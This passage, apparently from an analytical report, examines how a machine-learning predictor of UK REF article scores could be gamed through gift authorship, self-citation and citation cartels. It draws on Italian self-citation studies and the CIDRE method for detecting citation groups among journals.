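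A university that did this for 200 articles at 3* would expect a net gain of £60,000. But with a fixed budget, the money would come from other universities. If they all did the same, their shares might hardly change, although each would have paid the costs. A university that refused to join in would lose money.

A predictor could also weaken the incentive to do better research. Suppose a 4* score is worth £30,000, and an extra experiment costs £4,000 and would raise the chance of a panel awarding 4* by 15 percentage points. If panels read every article, the expected benefit is £4,500, which exceeds the cost. A model has no direct measure of the experiment, but the experiment might raise the chance of the model predicting 4* by five points because the article later attracts more citations. If the model scores half of the articles, the expected benefit falls to £3,000, which is less than the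 cost.

In practice, universities and researchers would make different calculations. The university receives the funding, while the author may gain a promotion and bears much of the risk to their reputation. Both also have to estimate p and d, and people often estimate badly. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, draw on psychological research showing that people give too much weight to small chances and fear losses more than they value equal gains. They also give the example of loan applicants, who tend to make small adjustments if they think they are just below the threshold and give up if they think they are far below it. If researchers behave similarly, articles that seem close to 4* would attract the most gaming.

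### Changing the research, the label or the submission

Universities and researchers could respond to a predictor by changing the research itself. Thelwall and colleagues expected the Wolverhampton system to encourage work in highly cited areas, with large successful teams and perhaps prestigious methods. Some of these changes would be improvements. But a researcher who chose a randomised trial because the model gave higher scores to papers that used the vocabulary of trials might abandon a question that only interviews could answer.

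Changing the information a predictor uses about a paper is easier than improving the study. Researchers can add a co-author, list another institution, or rewrite an abstract to resemble those in prestigious journals. These changes usually don't make the research better, although rewriting an abstract can make it clearer.

A university can also change which articles it submits without changing the articles themselves. Productive departments publish far more than the REF requires, so they have plenty to choose from. Focus group participants told Thelwall and colleagues that universities might prefer articles with very long author lists, and said this already happened. They thought that in fields such as chemistry and physics, where researchers publish many articles, a predictor might mainly affect which ones universities submitted. They also suggested that a university might move work to a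 Unit that did not use the model.

Selecting articles by predicted score takes little effort and no dishonesty, but it can still make predictions less accurate. The articles with the highest predicted scores include many good ones and some that the model overrates, so a university that chooses by predicted score will select more overrated articles than one that chooses by reading. Even without the REF's own model, it could use citations and journals as a rough substitute.

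### Would a complicated model deter gaming?

Thelwall and colleagues argue that using many inputs would discourage gaming. This argument is strongest where authors cannot tell whether changing an input would raise or lower their score, and so have little reason to change it. For example, the model might predict lower scores for humanities-oriented work in high-impact journals.

Page length supports this argument because its effect varied by subject. Longer articles tended to score lower in Chemistry and Physics, for example, so padding an article there could easily backfire. The experiment in Kenya also offers some indirect support, because participants found it harder to change complex behaviours, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple ones, such as the average length. In another part, participants could earn money if an app guessed from their phone use that, for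 example, they had a high income. Standard models performed 23% worse on average when participants knew the rule. Keeping a rule obscure can therefore protect against gaming, at least for a while.

The number of inputs matters less than whether people can find one that is easy to change and usually raises the score. If a model has a thousand inputs and one is the author count, people can change that count without knowing anything about the other 999. In Kenya, people found it easier to change the calls and texts they made than those they received. Author lists are like outgoing calls because authors control them directly, while citations usually depend on other people.

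The direction of an input's effect may also be public knowledge. Thelwall and colleagues published their reasons for choosing each input, along with correlations between journal citation rates and 2014 REF scores. The correlations were 0.67 in Economics and Econometrics, 0.55 in Biological Sciences and 0.52 in Clinical Medicine, but only 0.02 in Area Studies. An economist could guess from this, without seeing the model, that it favoured highly cited journals.

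A university can also rely on the average effect across its articles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adding a well-cited author to 100 articles raises nine predictions by one grade, lowers three by one and leaves 88 unchanged. Any one author would probably see no benefit, but the university would gain a net six grades. A complicated model prevents this only if the average effect is close to zero or negative, or if it varies so much between subjects that a general policy would not be worthwhile.

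The REF model would have extra protection because the team proposed to train it afresh for each exercise, after researchers had written their articles. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a similar situation, in which people know the earlier rules but cannot see the current one. They assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, with each rule counting γ times as much as the one after it (γ is between 0 and 1). If γ is 0.5 and there have been three rules, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, from latest to earliest.

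Hiding the rule in this setting can increase the assessor's errors, even when it prevents people from responding exactly to the rule. Some people change their inputs in ways that do not help them under the current rule, which makes it harder for the assessor to work out the original inputs. In some cases, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The result concerns worst cases in a long series of yes-or-no decisions, so it does not provide an estimate for the REF.

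Other theoretical work also finds that secrecy can help or hurt. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error caused by hiding a rule, and identify conditions under which an assessor does better to publish it. Podimata notes that this price can also be negative, in which case hiding the rule helps. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes partial disclosure, in which the assessor reveals enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to imitate them. This would be difficult for author counts, because any information that helps real collaborations present themselves would also help false ones.

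Complexity protects better against fine-tuning a single article than against a general policy of seeking more authors, more citations and better-known journals.

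## Author lists and gift authorship

Adding one author can change four of the Wolverhampton predictor's nine bibliometric inputs. For example, two colleagues at a British university might invite an eminent researcher from another country to become the third author of their finished paper. The paper would gain an author, an institution and a country, and the highest citation average among the authors would rise if the guest's articles are better cited than theirs.

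### What one more name can do to a prediction

The team took logarithms of the three counts, as it did with citations. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited*, a companion study using REF2021 scores, used ln(1 + x), where x is the number of authors. If the predictor treated all three counts this way, the guest would have the following effects on the two colleagues' paper and on an invented paper by a large team:

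| Input | Small team | Change in input | Large team | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2 to 3 | 1.10 to 1.39 | 20 to 21 | 3.04 to 3.09 |
| Institutions | 1 to 2 | 0.69 to 1.10 | 8 to 9 | 2.20 to 2.30 |
| Countries | 1 to 2 | 0.69 to 1.10 | 4 to 5 | 1.61 to 1.79 |
| Highest citation average | 1.1 to 2.4 | +1.3 | 2.4 to 2.4 | None |

Adding a third author to a paper raises the transformed author count about six times as much as adding a twenty-first. The 20-author team already includes someone as highly cited as the guest author, so adding the guest does not change the team's maximum citation figure.

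Adding an author cannot lower any of these four inputs. A little-cited gift author would lower the team's average citation record, but the predictor uses the maximum, which depends only on the most-cited author. Two further inputs describe the first author. The colleagues could change those too by listing their guest first, though few researchers would want to give up that position on their own paper.

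Taking the logarithm of the author count makes little difference to the most accurate algorithms, because a decision tree can separate two-author papers from three-author papers equally well with either number. Thelwall and colleagues found that, in fields where larger teams score higher, average scores rise quickly over the first few authors and then level off. The most useful thresholds for predicting scores are therefore probably at small team sizes, so small teams would have the most to gain from adding a gift author.

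Nobody has measured how far the guest would move a prediction, but a simpler model of the REF2021 scores gives a rough idea. *Which international co-authorships produce higher quality journal articles?*, by Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), estimates how an article's odds of a higher score vary with the number of authors, after accounting for each country's share of the author list. In this model:

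new odds / old odds = R^ln(new number of authors / old number of authors)

R is the factor by which the odds rise when an article has about 2.7 times as many authors. The team estimated R separately for each of the REF's four main panels, which group the Units of Assessment by broad subject. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula.

| Main panel | R | Rise in odds, 2 to 3 authors | Rise in odds, 20 to 21 authors |
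|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 2.11 | 35% | 3.7% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1.31 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Social sciences | 1.24 | 9% | 1.1% |
| Arts and humanities | 1.14 | 5% | 0.6% |

In this model, adding a third author to a health or life sciences paper with a 40% chance of scoring 4* would raise that chance to 47%. The effect on the real predictor would probably be smaller, because its citation and journal inputs carry some of the same information. For example, government statisticians who analysed the 2014 REF with 32 variables found that an international team helped to predict a 4* score in only three of 36 fields. But many of those variables overlapped, so the analysis may have missed some real links.

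Having a foreign co-author seems to be linked to higher scores independently of team size. In 27 of the 34 Units, papers with at least one author outside the UK had higher odds of a good score than UK-only papers with equally many authors, and in 15 the difference was statistically significant. In Business and Economics, larger teams did no better once the model accounted for foreign authors, but papers with a foreign author did much better. A department in these subjects that wanted to raise its predicted scores would do better to add one co-author from abroad than three from its own staff. Panel members who discussed the system with Thelwall and colleagues worried that it might lead to "unnecessarily inviting international authors".

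Junior researchers already have reasons to want an eminent co-author. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019) compares pairs of researchers with similar early publications, citations and institutional prestige. Those who had written a paper with a top scientist in their first three years tended to receive more citations over the rest of their careers. Top scientists may have picked the more promising people, but an ambitious researcher might reasonably conclude that the co-authorship itself helped. A predictor that rewarded papers for having top scientists as co-authors would strengthen this motive and give university managers the same one.

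### Do larger teams do better research?

The predictor's designers had good reason to include team size. Thelwall and colleagues compared the number of authors with the panel's score for 122,331 articles. The correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4 in all the health, life and physical sciences, and also exceeded 0.2 in Archaeology and Sport. They were weak in engineering and many social sciences, and close to zero in most of the arts and humanities. When the team grouped articles by Scopus's subject categories instead, they found a negative correlation in decision sciences, which include operations research and some statistics.

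Universities submit their best work to the REF, so this data contains few weak articles, which probably makes the correlations lower than they would be for all research. However, an earlier study of 16,554 articles in biology and medicine found a correlation of only 0.09 between the number of authors and the ratings that experts gave after publication. The strength of the link may therefore depend on how the experts judge quality. In the health and life sciences, the REF's criteria allow panels to consider a study's scale and logistical difficulty, which would favour some kinds of large project.

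Rewarding collaboration is partly sound, because collaboration could improve research. A vaccine trial needs many people to recruit patients and collect data, and a larger trial gives a more reliable answer. A survey designer and a statistician can each do the part they know best. Some particle physics experiments would be impossible for a small group. A predictor that rewarded larger teams might encourage researchers to attempt such projects.

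But large teams can also be cautious and hard to coordinate, and other factors may explain the correlation. A big grant can pay for both better equipment and more staff, while a talented researcher may produce good work and attract collaborators. Thelwall and colleagues warn that researchers cannot use their results to decide whether to add someone to a particular team. They think the findings should reassure funders who encourage large teams in the health, life and physical sciences, but advise more caution elsewhere. A philosopher who took on co-authors to raise a predicted quality score could waste time on meetings and write a worse paper.

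Team size is linked much more consistently to citations than to quality scores. Articles with more authors had higher normalised citation scores in every Unit, including those, such as Art and Design, where the panel did not give them higher quality scores. Each author may bring readers who know their work, or researchers may collaborate more on topics that attract citations. If the first explanation is right, adding an eminent guest author could eventually raise a fifth input, the article's own citation score.

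### How common is gift authorship?

Most of the evidence on gift authorship comes from surveys in the health sciences. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combines 19 of them and uses the term "honorary authors" for gift authors. Some surveys referred to the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which include requirements that an author contribute substantially to the research and help write or revise the paper.

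| What researchers reported about a paper | Share of researchers | Surveys | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to have an honorary author, with no criteria given | 26% | 6 | 2,758 |
| Seemed to have an honorary author, with the editors' criteria given | 18% | 11 | 4,272 |
| Had a co-author whose reported contributions fell short of the criteria | 51% | 15 | 5,111 |
| Someone had asked them to include an honorary author | 10% | 11 | 3,663 |
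| They had added an honorary author | 16% | 2 | 823 |

The gap between 18% and 51% comes largely from different definitions. A technician who collected all the data but never commented on a draft would fail the editors' criteria, yet few colleagues would call that authorship a gift. The 51% therefore probably includes many people who did useful work. The percentages also measure how many researchers reported a problem, not how many authors were undeserving.

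The review rated all 19 surveys as methodologically weak. They may also miss many cases because, as Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) point out in *Quantitative research assessment*, admitting to gift authorship is risky. The surveys are good evidence that the practice is common in medicine, but they cannot give a precise rate. There is less evidence from other subjects, where authorship customs differ. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, a review of strategic co-authorship, reports survey results suggesting that about one in four researchers in the United States and Canada have included honorary authors.

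Many gift authorships go to senior people whose names do not help the paper's reputation. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* combines ten surveys of health researchers, 20% of whom said their department routinely added a senior member as an author on every paper. About half the respondents thought this was never or rarely justified.

Adding the authors' head of department to a paper would raise its author count, and perhaps the highest citation average among its authors, but would usually add no institution or country. A predictor would give authors a reason to add someone from another institution or country instead. The closest existing practice is what *Undeserved authorship in surgical research*, a survey of European surgeons, calls guest authorship, in which authors add a respected senior name in the hope of improving a paper's chances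 of publication or its impact. A better predicted score would give them another reason to do this.

Some researchers buy places on the author lists of papers produced by companies known as paper mills. These papers are usually fraudulent. Ioannidis and Maniadis report that the sales can take place before a paper goes to a journal or even after the journal has accepted it. Paper mills have accounted for a growing proportion of retractions, but nobody knows how many of their papers remain undetected. Their usual customers want a publication to their name. A university trying to raise its predicted scores would instead have to persuade a distinguished person to add their name to a paper that its staff had already written.

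### Do assessment rules lengthen author lists?

The surveys do not show how much gift authorship results from research assessment. A good test would compare author numbers before and after a country changed its assessment rules, using a similar country without the change as a benchmark. It would also need to distinguish gift authors from real contributors, since a rule might encourage both.

The existing evidence of gaming is thin. *Is big team research fair in national research assessments?*, by Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), cites studies of Norway and Morocco to support the view that performance-based funding seems to increase collaboration. But international collaboration has grown for a century, so a rise after a new funding rule may have other causes. Norway also divides credit among authors, which ought to discourage gift authorship, so more collaboration there is weak evidence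 of gaming.

The REF gives each university full credit for a co-authored article, however many authors it has. This could tempt universities to submit articles from large projects in which their staff played a small part. To see how much full credit mattered, Thelwall and colleagues recalculated each department's average score, giving an article with n authors a weight of 1/n. The weighting reduced 11,972 Clinical Medicine articles to the equivalent of 1,255, but reduced 1,964 History articles only to 1,806.

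The averages hardly changed in most subjects. The median correlation between the two versions was 0.98, with lower correlations in Physics (0.88) and Archaeology (0.84). One archaeology department dropped from second place to fourteenth. The team found little evidence in most fields that universities used large collaborations to boost their averages.

This is only mildly reassuring, because if every university exploited large projects equally, their relative positions would stay much the same under either method. The comparison would also not reveal a third author added to a paper without contributing, because the paper's weight would change only from one-half to one-third. And panels scored all these articles, so universities had less reason to add names than under a predictor that counted authors.

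### Removing author counts or dividing the credit

The simplest remedy for gift authorship is to drop the numbers of authors, institutions and countries from the predictor, along with the highest citation average among the authors. A guest author would then have no direct effect on the score unless listed first. Honest collaborators would lose any bonus for team size but would not be penalised. The predictor would also lose a useful indicator of quality in the sciences. A guest could still attract extra readers and citations, so some incentive to add one would remain, though it would be smaller and less certain.

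Another approach is to divide the credit for an article among its authors without changing the predictor. Norway, Australia and South Korea use versions of this method. Denmark gives co-authored work somewhat more than an equal share, presumably to avoid discouraging collaboration, while Flanders gives it full credit.

Dividing credit among authors can make gift authorship unattractive. In the earlier invented example, a 3* article was worth £10,000 and adding a gift author had an expected benefit of £600. If the university receives one author's share of a two-author paper, it gets £5,000. Adding the gift author would raise the paper's total value to £10,600 but reduce the university's share to £3,533. With 20 existing authors, the university's share would rise from £500 to about £505, which would not cover the £300 cost of arranging the gift.

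Under the same arithmetic, a university can lose money by adding a co-author who improves a paper. A two-author paper with a 20% chance of scoring 4*, worth £40,000, and an 80% chance of scoring 3*, worth £10,000, has an expected value of £16,000, of which the university receives £8,000. If a statistician from elsewhere joined as a third author and doubled the chance of 4*, the expected value would rise to £22,000, but the university's share would fall to a third, or £7,333.

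The incentive to add gift authors depends heavily on how the assessor divides credit. The REF comparison gave a university one author's share even if all the authors worked there, which Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge is unfair. Counting all of a university's authors would be fairer, but it would reward giving authorship to local colleagues. A university with one of a paper's two authors could raise its share from one-half to two-thirds by adding another of its own staff.

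Weighting articles by 1/n in an average creates a different loophole, because a department can raise its average by adding authors to its weakest articles. If a department has one single-author article at 4* and another at 2*, its average is 3. Adding a second author to the weaker article halves its weight and raises the average to 3.33.

Equal shares also don't reflect how teams usually divide their work. *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) reports that first authors generally contribute most and that middle authors tend to do less of the writing and experimental design. Harmonic counting accounts for this by giving the second author half as much credit as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Three authors would receive about 55%, 27% and 18%. This would be arbitrary in fields that list authors alphabetically, and it would give the least credit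 to the senior researcher whom many teams list last.

Giving most of the credit to the first author can also discourage collaboration. Early-career astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) had to consider whether joining a project without becoming first author would harm their careers, and some turned such offers down. Their accounts show how hard it is to judge a contribution from outside. One postdoc complained, "I have 7 co-authors, but I am doing all the work", although the co-authors had suggested ways to extend the analysis, some of which the postdoc thought were good.

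### Checking who did the work

Many journals ask authors to publish a statement of what each of them did, often using a standard list of roles called CRediT. This makes gift authorship a little harder, because someone has to invent a specific contribution instead of just adding a name. The statement takes a few minutes to fill in, and it also helps honest specialists, whose work might otherwise go unnoticed in the middle of a long author list.

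A contribution statement does not show how well someone did their part or what share of the credit they deserve. Ioannidis and Maniadis argue that authors can game the stated roles as easily as the author list, and that there is hardly any way to verify them. They suggest looking instead for researchers with unusual publication patterns, such as those who publish more than one full article every five days or whose output jumps after they become powerful administrators. This could expose people who accept many gift authorships, but it would probably miss an eminent professor who accepts two or three a year.

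Universities may submit a co-authored output to the REF only for a member of staff who made a substantial contribution to it, and panels can ask for evidence. Under REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019), the six health and life science sub-panels and the physics sub-panel required a statement for papers with more than 15 authors, unless the member of staff was the lead or corresponding author. In the health and life sciences, the university had to confirm that this person had helped to design, organise, conduct or analyse the study, and to draft or critique the paper. In physics, the university had up to 100 words to explain the person's role. If a sub-panel did not accept the claim, it graded the output as unclassified for that university.

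This discourages universities from claiming credit for projects their staff barely took part in, and it requires nothing extra of most honest collaborators. Few claims seem to have failed, since only 318 of the articles supplied to the Wolverhampton team, about 0.2%, had a score of zero, and some of those were reviews or did not count as research.

The REF's check on author contributions would do almost nothing to stop eminent researchers being added as guest authors. A paper with three authors has far too few to trigger the check, which examines only the university's own member of staff, who did the work. Once a sub-panel accepts that person's contribution, it assesses the paper as a whole without considering who did what. This is reasonable when experts read the paper, because an idle co-author does not make it better. But if a predictor counts authors, someone would need to verify that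 every listed author contributed, including those at foreign universities, over which the REF has no authority.

This gap will remain in the next exercise. Under rules last updated in January 2026, each co-authored output will still count in full, and checks on contributions should broadly follow the 2021 approach (REF 2029, 2025). Universities will also have to report the number of co-authors on each output.

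## Citation counts, self-citation and citation cartels

Researchers can raise an article's citation count directly by citing it themselves, persuading colleagues to cite it, or paying for citations. Most articles would need only a few extra citations because of how the predictor counts them.

### What five extra citations are worth

Because the normalised citation score uses a logarithm, extra citations help little-cited articles most. With a field average of 1.5, five more citations would change the scores of two articles as follows:

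| Article | Citations | Normalised citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Little cited | 2 to 7 | 0.73 to 1.39 |
| Well cited | 50 to 55 | 2.62 to 2.68 |

The little-cited article gains about ten times as much as the well-cited one and moves from below its field's average of 1 to well above it. The well-cited article would need 85 extra citations to match that gain.

Far more articles have between two and seven citations than between 50 and 55, so five extra citations lift an article with two past many more competitors than they would an article with 50. This makes the article with two more likely to cross a threshold in the predictor's decision trees, although a bigger rise in the score does not guarantee a better prediction.

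Thelwall and colleagues say their model could, for example, confidently place an article at 1* or 2* if it was uncited, had a single new author, appeared in a rarely cited journal and used no recognised research method. A few arranged citations would remove one of these signs of weakness. A university would gain most by arranging citations for articles on the border between 3* and 4*, where a higher grade brings the most money.

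The same citations also affect other inputs. If the little-cited article's first author has nine other articles, their citation average would rise by about 0.07, and the predictor would use the higher average for all their first-authored articles. The citation rate of a journal with 200 articles would rise by only about 0.003, so a single author has little influence over that input, though an editor may have more.

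Dividing by the field average gives some protection if researchers worldwide arrange citations. Suppose this raised a field's average from 1.5 to 1.8. The average article would still score 1, but an article with four citations, none of them arranged, would fall from 1.07 to 0.89. If only British researchers arranged citations, the worldwide average would hardly move, and they would keep almost all of their gain.

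### From self-citation to purchase

Many self-citations are necessary because researchers build on their earlier results, and leaving out the reference could make old work look new. Self-citation becomes gaming when the earlier paper contributes nothing to the new one, which only a reader who knows both papers can judge.

Researchers who cite their own papers may also lead other people to cite them. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, mention an estimate that each extra self-citation leads to roughly one more citation from others after a year, and roughly three after five years. Researchers may cite their best work most, which could explain part of this link. But if the estimate is even roughly right, removing self-citations from the count would leave much of their benefit.

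Two researchers can avoid a high self-citation rate by agreeing to cite each other. Anyone who looks at the pair can see the trade, but a larger group can hide it better. If A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, no two members cite each other. Ioannidis and Maniadis note that one or two people may collect most of the citations while the rest receive other kinds of favours. Some citations come from people who never agreed to a trade, such as authors pressed by a referee to cite the referee's papers.

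Researchers can also buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, examined about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and came across a service that sold citations. Posing as a fictional author, they bought 50. Their survey of staff at highly ranked universities also confirmed that evaluators widely use Google Scholar. The purchase shows that a market for citations exists, but not how many researchers use it.

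Google Scholar is an easy target because it counts references from almost any kind of document. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes an experiment with a non-existent researcher and faked citations, and warns that anyone could do the same. The Wolverhampton predictor used Scopus, which selects the publications it covers, so someone selling citations would have to place them in those publications. That is harder, but paper mills already get fraudulent papers into journals.

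Because of the logarithm, a buyer would gain most by spreading citations across several articles. Fifty citations would raise one article that already had two from 0.73 to 2.65. Split evenly among ten such articles, they would raise each from 0.73 to 1.39, for a total gain more than three times as large. Five extra citations per article would also attract less suspicion than 50 on one.

### Italy's citation thresholds

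The most detailed evidence that researchers respond to citation rules comes from Italy. A 2010 law introduced a national qualification that academics need to become associate or full professors. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, applicants generally had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index. An h-index of 20 means a researcher has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. ANVUR, the agency that also runs Italy's research assessment, first set the thresholds at the median for people who already held the rank. The agency counted self-citations, so applicants could raise two of the three measures by citing themselves.

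Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, found that self-citation rose most among the scientists with the most to gain. They studied almost 900 scientists in four fields between 2002 and 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering used the citation thresholds. Applied economics judged candidates on their publications without counting citations, so it served as a comparison. A blog post by the team, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (2018), lists the main increases in self-citations per article:

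| Field | Assistant professors | Associate professors | Full professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | +0.85 (179%) | +0.63 (91%) | +0.55 (43%) |
| Psychiatry | +1.88 (73%) | +1.24 (61%) | – |
| Genetics | +0.75 (33%) | – | – |

Applied economics showed no significant increase. In the other three fields, self-citation grew faster among less-cited scientists, who were more likely to need help reaching a threshold. The largest percentage increase was among assistant professors in managerial engineering, who started low and went from roughly 0.5 self-citations per article to 1.3. Other explanations remain possible because economics was the only comparison field and may have differed in some way unrelated to the thresholds, but the differences between ranks also fit the incentive.

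Counting self-citations cannot reveal trades between researchers. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019), tried to capture both by looking at whole countries. They called their measure inwardness:

inwardness = 100 × country self-citations / all citations to the country's papers

A country self-citation occurs when the citing and cited papers share at least one country. An Italian citation cartel would therefore raise Italy's inwardness even if none of its members cited themselves.

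They compared Italy with ten other countries that produce a lot of research. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers from 2000 to 30.7% for papers from 2016. Until 2008, it grew only slightly faster than the average. From 2008 to 2016, it grew by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 in Germany, which came second, and an average of 4.0 across all eleven countries. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

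Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. One was growth in international collaboration, which would raise inwardness because each paper would have more countries in common with the papers citing it. But collaboration had not grown unusually in Italy. The other was that Italian researchers had moved into narrower topics that mainly interested other Italians. The team had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible that it had happened in most fields at once, and only in Italy.

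Italy's inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, before the citation thresholds existed. The thresholds could still have contributed to this early rise, because the measure assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper. If a researcher responded to the rules in 2013 by citing their own 2010 paper, the figure for 2010 would rise.

### How large was the Italian response?

Abramo and colleagues object that the inwardness measure counts too many citations as self-citations. If an American paper cites a paper by an Italian and an American, the citation counts as an Italian self-citation, even if the citing author has never met the Italian. The measure also covers humanities scholars and researchers outside universities, who were not subject to the citation thresholds.

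The measure also gave papers unequal time to collect citations, from 17 years for those published in 2000 to only one year for those published in 2016. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so inwardness rises for recent papers even if nobody changes their behaviour. Baccini and Petrovich (2023) acknowledged this in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* and repeated the analysis, counting citations to every paper over two calendar years. With this correction, self-citation had fallen in most countries. Italy was still the only one of the original eleven with an anomalous trend, and it began to diverge in 2010.

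Italy also stood out on a stricter measure, which counts a citation only if the citing and cited papers share an Italian author. This answers the objection about foreign co-authors. The gap between the broad and strict measures remained fairly stable in Italy, which suggests that most of the anomaly came from researchers citing themselves. Citation trading between researchers who were not co-authors would have widened the gap, although a small amount could have gone unnoticed.

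Abramo and colleagues studied 15,037 Italian professors, comparing 2008–12 with 2013–17. They counted how many of a professor's own recent papers were cited in each of that professor's new publications. The average rose from 1.74 to 2.00, but the professors also had more papers to cite in the second period. After adjusting for this and for differences such as field, number of co-authors and breadth of research, the increase was 9.5%.

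| Position after the first round of the qualification | Increase in self-citation |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified for promotion | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified for promotion | 4.2% |
| Associate professors who had qualified for promotion | 3.3% |

The associate professors who had already qualified had little more to gain from the thresholds. If their 3.3% change in self-citation reflects what would have happened anyway, the incentive raised self-citation by about 11% among those who had not qualified. But the unqualified group had cited themselves less to begin with, so they may partly have been catching up. Full professors needed no promotion, but they had to pass thresholds to sit on the qualification committees.

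Professors also varied widely in their response. About 41% did not cite themselves more after the change, and only 22 of 14,259 showed an extreme increase. Abramo and colleagues add that some may have become more careful to credit their earlier work. They also defend the reform itself, citing evidence that it sharply reduced the promotion of unproductive academics.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, looked instead at a list of the world's most-cited scientists in 2017. The 2,303 Italians on it generally had self-citation rates similar to those of German, French and Japanese scientists. However, 2.1% of the Italians cited themselves at least as often as others cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in the study's five other countries. These frequent self-citers tended to rank low on the list. D'Antuono and Ciavarella concluded that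 the problem was minor among leading scientists and probably greater among less-cited ones.

These studies can be reconciled more easily than their authors' dispute suggests. Leading scientists had usually passed any threshold already, whereas the assistant professors in managerial engineering had strong reasons to cite themselves and had rarely done so before. The 9.5% increase is an average over people with very different incentives. Together, the studies make it likely that the rules increased self-citation, but none can show how much of the increase was undeserved.

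An average increase of this size, about 0.17 more self-citations per publication, would hardly affect the quality predictor. It would raise an article with two citations from 0.73 to about 0.77. A minority who arranged five citations for each weak article would affect the predictor far more.

The Italian case is also relevant to whether using many inputs discourages gaming. Baccini and colleagues point out that researchers seem to have responded even though the rules used three indicators and expert committees made the final decision. However, the same citations could raise two of those indicators, and everyone knew the thresholds. The predictor's thousand inputs would be harder to target, although citations usually point in the same direction in the subjects where it works best.

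### Rewards close to the researcher

Baccini and Petrovich extended the comparison to 50 countries and found anomalous self-citation trends in 12, including Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia, Pakistan and Colombia. All 12 had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications and citations. Malaysia, for example, set a target in 2007 for the percentage of academics with at least 100 citations, and self-citation rose in the following years. Indonesia launched an index in 2017 that influenced grants, promotions and salaries. Some of the index's top scorers had cited their own work excessively or joined networks whose members cited one another.

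This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Baccini and Petrovich examined national policies in detail only after they had identified the unusual countries. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also use citations to evaluate universities, yet show no anomaly. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that the anomaly depends on how directly citations affect a person's salary or career. Italian academics could not get a professorship without passing the thresholds, while a Swedish researcher's citations were one small part of a formula for funding the whole university. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the differences between ranks in Italy.

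Citation gaming may be milder under a REF predictor than it was in Italy, because the REF pays universities rather than individuals. But much of this difference could disappear if universities used predicted scores to decide whom to hire and promote.

### Telling a cartel from a small field

One sign of a cartel is that an author's citations come from very few people. Ioannidis and Maniadis explain that most researchers receive citations from many others, each of whom supplies a tiny share. In a cartel, a handful of people may supply more than half, or even more than 80%.

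Experts in a very small field can produce the same pattern honestly. If only a dozen people study a particular family of beetles, most citations to any one of them will come from the other eleven. An evaluator cannot tell from the pattern alone whether they are helping one another or citing the only relevant papers.

Normal self-citation rates also vary between fields. Ioannidis and Maniadis report self-citation rates for the most-cited authors in each field, counting citations by a paper's co-authors as self-citations. Among these authors, a rate of 30% would put an economist in the top 1% of their field, but a mathematician would need more than 37% to reach the top 5%. Young researchers also tend to have much higher rates than senior ones. A single limit for everyone would therefore flag many honest mathematicians and miss some economists with unusually high rates.

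Self-citation counts that include citations from co-authors can also overstate how often researchers cite themselves. By this definition, self-citations made up 92% of the 2017 citations of one Italian researcher on the list of leading scientists. Abramo and colleagues checked her papers by hand and found that she herself accounted for under 25%. She had written almost all of her papers with a much more prolific colleague, who often cited their joint work.

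Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, designed a method called CIDRE that allows for ordinary differences between fields. It looks for groups of journals rather than groups of authors, but the same reasoning could apply to either. The method works in four steps:

1. It estimates how many citations each journal would normally give every other journal, based on their sizes and on how often journals in their fields cite one another. Eighty citations might be normal between two large cancer journals but suspicious between a dentistry journal and an engineering journal.
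2. It discards every link that chance could explain under this model. The citations on the remaining links count as excessive.
3. It gives each journal a donor score, for the share of excessive citations it gives to the rest of the group, and a recipient score, for the share it receives from them. It removes journals that score 0.15 or less on both, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until no more journals drop out.
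4. It divides the surviving journals into connected groups and reports those with more than 50 internal citations.

Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals. They compared the results with 22 groups that the Journal Citation Reports, an annual ranking now owned by Clarivate, had suspended for excessive citations between journals. CIDRE found 12 of these groups, including 10 that it flagged before their suspension. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22, because they mostly found ordinary research communities. Some groups that CIDRE missed had few citations in the database, which sometimes left out retracted papers. When the team restored two retracted papers, CIDRE found one of the groups it had missed.

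CIDRE also found 159 groups that had not been suspended from the ranking. Some looked suspicious, such as a group of engineering journals in which one author had written 23 papers containing 313 citations to their own recent work. But in a group of crystallography journals, two had cited one paper in a third 594 times. The paper described a widely used computer program, and the two journals required authors who used the program to cite it. CIDRE detected the anomaly, but a person had to determine that the citations were proper.

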